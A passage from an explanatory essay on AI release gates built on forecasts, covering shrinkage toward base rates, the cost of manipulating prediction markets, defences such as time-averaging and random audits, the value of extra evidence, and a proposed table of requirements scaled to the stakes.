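Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards the base rate, which is how often the event happens in similar cases. For the release gate, suppose that the reported log-odds equal the well-informed log-odds plus noise, where the well-informed figure is what someone who had read all the available evidence correctly would give. The best estimate of the log-odds is then

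(1 − w) × base-rate log-odds + w × reported log-odds

where w is the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences in risk. If w is 1, there is no noise and the developer can take the report at face value. If w is 0, the report is worthless.

This simplification assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, is equally likely to raise or lower the forecast, and is equally large for every model. It also averages log-odds, whereas an exact calculation would average probabilities. That makes little difference in the main example, where both methods give a trigger of about 12% if the well-informed log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.

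To find the trigger, set the best estimate equal to the action threshold and solve for the report. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94, and those of a 2% base rate are −3.89. With w at 0.5, the report must reach

(−2.94 + 0.5 × 3.89) / 0.5 ≈ −2.0,

which is a probability of about 12%. With w at 0.9, about 5.5% is enough. The table repeats the calculation for incidents of different sizes, with the base rate still at 2% and the cost of holding the model back still at $1 million.

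| Loss from an incident | Action threshold | Best choice without a forecast | Report that reverses it, w = 0.5 | Report that reverses it, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | Release | Above 75% | Above 25% |
| $20 million | 5% | Release | Above 12% | Above 5.5% |
| $200 million | 0.5% | Hold | Below 0.12% | Below 0.43% |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | Hold | Below 0.001% | Below 0.03% |

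As the stakes rise, the action threshold falls below the base rate, and the default changes from releasing the model to holding it back. For a $2 billion incident, a noisy forecast can then hardly ever justify a release, because it would have to put the chance of the incident at about one in 80,000.

The base rate can change the default too. If 10% of similar releases led to an incident, the developer should hold back a model that could cause a $20 million loss unless it had evidence that the risk was lower. With w at 0.5, the report would have to fall to about 2.4% to justify a release. Any report between 2.4% and 12% leads to opposite decisions under the two base rates, even at the same stakes. The default can matter as much as the stakes, and a developer may not know which default is right. One incident in 50 comparable releases suggests a base rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval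 runs from 0.05% to about 11%.

### Estimating the weight

Satopää and colleagues estimated information and noise separately in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For forecasts on 140 questions, made a month before the answers were known, their figures imply a w of about 0.24 for an untrained individual and 0.68 for a superforecaster. If the same weights held for the release gate, which uses a slightly different scale, a superforecaster would have to report about 8% to justify holding the model back, and an untrained person just over 50%.

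These weights are for single forecasters, and combining forecasts changes them. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. A developer would have to estimate w for the aggregation method it uses.

For some pools, w should be above 1. Suppose the base rate is 2%, and two engineers have each found an independent warning sign that alone raises the risk to 6%. Their average is 6%, but the two signs together imply about 17%, so the developer should double the average's distance from the base rate in log-odds. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that the right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The developer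 should probably shrink the average toward the base rate if the forecasters have all read the same test report, but may need to move it further away if they are specialists who have each examined a different part of the system.

The direct way to estimate w is to fit a calibration slope, like those Le estimated for Kalshi, to the developer's past forecasts. The precision depends mainly on the number of incidents in the record. If the reported log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.4, estimating w to within 0.2 takes roughly 50 incidents, which means about 2,500 releases at a 2% base rate. In the tournament, where about 19% of the events happened, about 330 questions would have been enough. Even there the estimates were unstable, and the weight for untrained individuals comes to 0.16 and 0.27 on two other sets of questions.

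The developer could compare early forecasts with later, better-informed ones instead of waiting for incidents. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the trade-off in a simulation, where final outcomes are the least biased benchmark but the noisiest, and market prices are less noisy but more biased. The developer could also put the same questions to two separately recruited pools of forecasters. The correlation between the pools' log-odds equals w if their errors are independent, but shared errors would inflate it and make the forecasts look more reliable than they are.

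A developer that can't estimate w precisely can still check whether that uncertainty affects its decision. If w is between 0.5 and 0.9 and the base rate is 2%, a report above 12% justifies holding the model back and one below 5.5% justifies releasing it. The developer needs a better estimate of w or more evidence only if the report falls between those figures.

### The manipulation test

Shrinkage deals with errors that have no particular direction, but a manipulator introduces errors chosen to change the decision. A gate therefore needs a separate test of whether moving the forecast across the trigger would cost an attacker more than she would gain. The cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets failed such a test. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) describes how a trader used $10 million to inflate the platform's price for a token, borrowed more than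 $116 million against that token, and defaulted.

Suppose a rival, investor or executive would gain $1 million from the release of a model whose true risk is 8%. She has to push the release market down to 4%. By the formulas given earlier for the logarithmic market maker, this takes an outlay of 0.69b but has an expected loss of only

b × [0.08 ln(0.08/0.04) + 0.92 ln(0.92/0.96)] ≈ 0.016b.

For the expected loss to exceed $1 million, b must be about $61 million. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) sets out, the sponsor can lose at most the market maker's starting cost, which for a market that opens at 50% is b ln 2, or about $43 million. The sponsor must therefore risk about $43 for every dollar of prize. To deter an employee with a $50,000 launch bonus, the developer would have to risk about $2.1 million.

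Opening the market at 5% changes the subsidy, but it could still be expensive. With b at $61 million, the developer would lose at most about $3 million if no incident occurred, but up to $184 million if one did.

The size of the outlay stops some attackers at much lower cost to the developer. An employee who can raise only $100,000 can't complete the push if b is above about $144,000. At that value of b, the developer can lose no more than about $100,000 if the market opens at 50%. But this works only against attackers who are short of cash. A rival company could raise the money and would expect to get back nearly 98% of it.

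These figures assume that nobody trades against the attacker. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that later traders will partly undo a push, and the attacker must pay again after each reversal. If she had to push the price eleven times, b could fall to about $5.6 million and the possible subsidy to $3.9 million. A developer that reads the price at an announced time shouldn't count on these reversals.

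The same test applies to other kinds of forecast. In the earlier pool of fifty, fourteen dishonest members could force a release even when the pool uses the median forecast. If each would lie for $10,000, the attack would cost $140,000, so the pool fails the test when the prize is $1 million. An ensemble that searches the open web may cost even less to attack, since a few false articles can be enough.

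Hernando-Veciana uses this attacker's cost to choose between averages. If the cost rises at an increasing rate the further she moves each price, the mean is the hardest to manipulate. If she pays a fixed amount for each price she corrupts, however far she moves it, the median is the hardest to manipulate. When both kinds of cost matter, a trimmed mean is best, at least when all the honest prices are equal. A developer that combines several markets should therefore lean towards a mean, and one that combines forecasts from people who might take bribes should lean towards a median. These results assume that honest prices lie symmetrically around the right value, which is doubtful when that value is close to 0%.

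Hall and Paschal's "reportable" label applies one standard to every political market, which suits a journalist choosing prices to quote. For a gate, the standard should rise with how much an attacker could gain from the decision. A market that costs $30,000 to move may be safe enough for a decision worth $5,000 to an attacker, but not for a major release.

### What other defences cost

A developer that can't afford such a subsidy has other ways to protect the gate.

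| Defence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged price | Slow response to real news | Nobody trades against the push |
| Several separately sourced forecasts | Payment for each source, and more needless holds if all must agree | The sources share a faulty report |
| Position limits | Honest traders can't bet much either | One person uses many accounts |
| Secret or randomised checks | Audits of models that turn out to be safe | Someone leaks the timing, or the attacker keeps up the push |
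| Human review | Staff time and delay | Reviewers give in to launch pressure or react to rumours |
| Staged or reversible release | Slower sales | The harm appears only at scale, or nobody can undo it |

Averaging has the best theoretical support. *Robust Benchmark Design* gives a theoretical basis for weighting prices by trading volume when traders profit from moving a benchmark. The World Economic Forum article *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) recommends widening the time window so that manipulated trades count for less. The window for the main foreign-exchange benchmark grew from one minute to five in 2015, after a scandal that cost banks $10 billion in fines.

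Polymarket's move to a 60-second average provides field evidence. Dai and colleagues looked at Bitcoin contracts in which one side seemed at least 90% certain to win. When unusually heavy late trading went against that side, it lost 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% afterwards, close to the normal rate of 2.0%. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

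However, that average protected the price of Bitcoin, which thousands of people trade every minute. In a release market with few traders, someone can keep pushing the price for the whole averaging window. A long window also makes the average slower to reflect real news. If the price stays at 3% for six and a half days and then jumps to 20% because a tester finds a flaw, the seven-day average is only 4.2% half a day later, so the gate still releases the model.

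At low probabilities, position limits make it much harder to push a price down than up. With b at $144,000 and PredictIt's former limit of $850 per trader, lowering the price from 8% to 4% takes 118 accounts, while eight honest traders can reverse the push. The limit therefore protects well against someone trying to force a release but poorly against a rival trying to block one, who needs only eight accounts to raise the price from 4% to 8%. Honest traders then need 118 accounts to bring it back down. Limits also restrain whoever rules on the outcome. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) shows that the larger the stake an arbiter may hold, the more she can gain from a false ruling.

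Randomised checks are most useful when the developer randomises its audits, not its releases. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific studies will replicate, though nobody will test most of those studies. The organisers can give every study a 5% chance of a replication attempt and scale up the payoffs to match, as in the decision markets described earlier. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

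*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies an inefficiency in random decisions, which sometimes require choosing an option that the forecasts rate as worse. A random audit avoids this inefficiency. The developer could ask forecasters whether an intensive test will find a severe flaw, the proxy suggested earlier, then run the test on a random 5% of models.

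Human review adds protection only if the reviewer has evidence of her own. She mostly adds delay if she sees only the 4% forecast and test report that the gate already uses. If she can hold a release but not force one, an employee gains nothing by lobbying her to override a high forecast.

Unlike the other defences, staged release limits the damage from a wrong forecast, whatever made it wrong. But it can't reveal every danger. If each user has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering an incident, a trial with 500 users has only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem, whereas a release to a million users is almost certain to cause at least one incident.

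### When to buy more evidence

More evidence is worth gathering only if it might change the decision. Its value is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding with the evidence, and that value must exceed the cost of the evidence plus the loss from the delay.

Suppose the adjusted forecast is 5% because the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and that releasing the model and holding it back each cost $1 million on average. A two-week outside test would identify the right figure 80% of the time. If the test indicates 2%, the risk is now 3.2%, and the developer releases the model at an average cost of $640,000. If it indicates 8%, the risk is now 6.8%, and the developer holds the model back at a cost of $1 million. The two results are equally likely, so the average cost with the test is $820,000, which makes the test worth $180,000. The developer should buy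 it if it costs $50,000 and the delay costs another $50,000.

If the two possible risks were 1% and 4%, the same test would be worth nothing, because the developer would release the model either way. If the incident and the delay each cost ten times as much, the delay would cost $500,000 and the test would be worth $1.8 million, but the testers might still charge $50,000. Higher stakes therefore justify spending much more on evidence, especially when the forecast is close to the threshold.

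The value of information also limits what the developer should pay for the forecast. Suppose the average risk across its models is 2% and the well-informed log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. A gate that uses a forecast with w at 0.5 and allows for the noise saves about $15,000 per model compared with releasing everything. A forecast without noise would save about $49,000.

Those sums are much smaller than the cost of securing a market against an attacker who stands to gain $1 million. With b at $61 million and an opening price of 5%, the developer would lose about $745,000 on average to well-informed traders if the true risk were 2%, which is 15 times what even a noise-free forecast is worth. At these stakes, a developer facing well-funded attackers should either rely on cheaper defences or not let the market price authorise a release.

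### Requirements for low, medium and high stakes

Drug regulation shows one way to set requirements by stakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), rates an AI model's risk by how bad a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the model. The higher the risk, the stricter the performance standards and the more the company may have to disclose.

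In one of the agency's examples, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and the rating is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong decision would also be serious there, but the rating is medium because the manufacturer independently measures a sample from every batch. An independent check can thus reduce how much evidence of reliability the forecast needs, even when the stakes are the same.

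US regulators also require more from exchanges when a contract is easier to manipulate. The law requires every contract on a regulated exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, reports that staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission now demand a stronger case from exchanges that want to list contracts on whether someone will say a particular word. One person can decide the outcome by speaking.

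The table below is a proposal for applying both ideas to forecast gates, not an established standard. Its cut-offs are judgments that a developer should adapt to its own costs.

| Requirement | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical decision | Which minor feature to launch first | A release that could cause a $20 million incident | A release that could kill people, cost billions or be impossible to recall |
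| Sources | One forecast | Two with separate evidence | Three with separate evidence, including direct testing |
| Track record | No obvious bias in past forecasts | About 300 resolved forecasts on related, more common events | The same, plus a written case for why the record applies |
| Allowance for noise | None | Same decision for every plausible w and base rate | Same as medium |
| Manipulation test | Outlay exceeds the attacker's likely budget | Expected cost exceeds the attacker's gain for every source that counts towards release | Assume that an attacker can move any forecast |
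| Reading the forecast | Average over a day | Average over several days, ending at a secret time | Same as medium, with an immediate hold if the forecast jumps |
| What the forecast may do | Decide automatically | Hold automatically; a person approves release | Hold automatically; never justify release by itself |

The hypothetical release gate falls in the middle column. Suppose the release market, with b at 1,000, is at 4%. A pool of security engineers estimates 6%, and an ensemble of AI models that can't see the market price gives 3%. The developer's best guess is a base rate of 2% and a w between 0.5 and 0.9.

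The market fails the manipulation test because an employee with a $50,000 bonus would expect to lose only about $16 by pushing the price from 8% to 4%. Its price therefore can't count in favour of a release. The ensemble's 3% stays below the 5% threshold whichever weight w the developer uses, but the engineers' 6% becomes 3.5% if w is 0.5 and 5.4% if w is 0.9. The model doesn't yet qualify for release because the engineers' forecast is below the threshold at one weight and above it at the other.

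The developer must now decide whether to buy the two-week test. If the risk has a 60% chance of being 2% and a 40% chance of being 8%, the average is 4.4%, about midway between the two adjusted figures. The test is then worth about $120,000 and costs $100,000 in total. If it finds nothing serious and the engineers lower their forecast to 3%, their adjusted figure is between 2.5% and 2.9%, and a manager can approve a release, preferably in stages.

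That approval still depends on the 2% base rate. With a base rate of 10% and w at 0.5, the engineers' new forecast would imply a risk of 5.5%, and the developer should hold the model back. If the developer has data on only 50 comparable releases, it can't rule out a 10% base rate from that record alone. It would need another reason to prefer 2%, such as evidence that safeguards have improved since the one incident. Without such a reason, the model fails the requirement, even though every forecast is now below 5%.

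### Whether strict requirements favour inaction

One objection to these requirements is that few forecasts will ever meet them, so developers will hold back useful models indefinitely. But a forecast that fails the requirements doesn't block a release by itself. It leaves the developer with its default, and for a $20 million incident with a well-supported 2% base rate, the default is to release. (In the middle column, a person can still approve a release on those grounds, without citing the forecast.)

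Allowing for noise can also reduce the number of models a developer holds back. Under the assumptions used to value the forecast, a gate that didn't correct for noise in a report with w = 0.5 would stop about 16% of models. Moving the trigger to 12% would cut this to less than 5%. The uncorrected gate would cost about $11,000 more per model than having no gate, because most of the models it stopped would have been safe enough to release.

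The objection is stronger at high stakes, where the default is to hold the release. If an incident would cost $200 million, the threshold is 0.5%, and a 2% base rate is enough to stop every release that lacks strong evidence of safety. This may be the right policy, but only if the developer has counted the full cost of waiting. If waiting would cost customers $5 million on top of the developer's $1 million, the threshold rises to 3% and the default is to release.

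Automatic holds also let rivals obstruct a release, since pushing up a low price costs so little. The developer could let each hold expire after, say, two weeks unless someone produces evidence about the model itself. A rival would then need more than a few dollars of Yes contracts to keep a safe model off the market. An engineer who had found a real flaw could still extend the hold by showing it to the reviewers.
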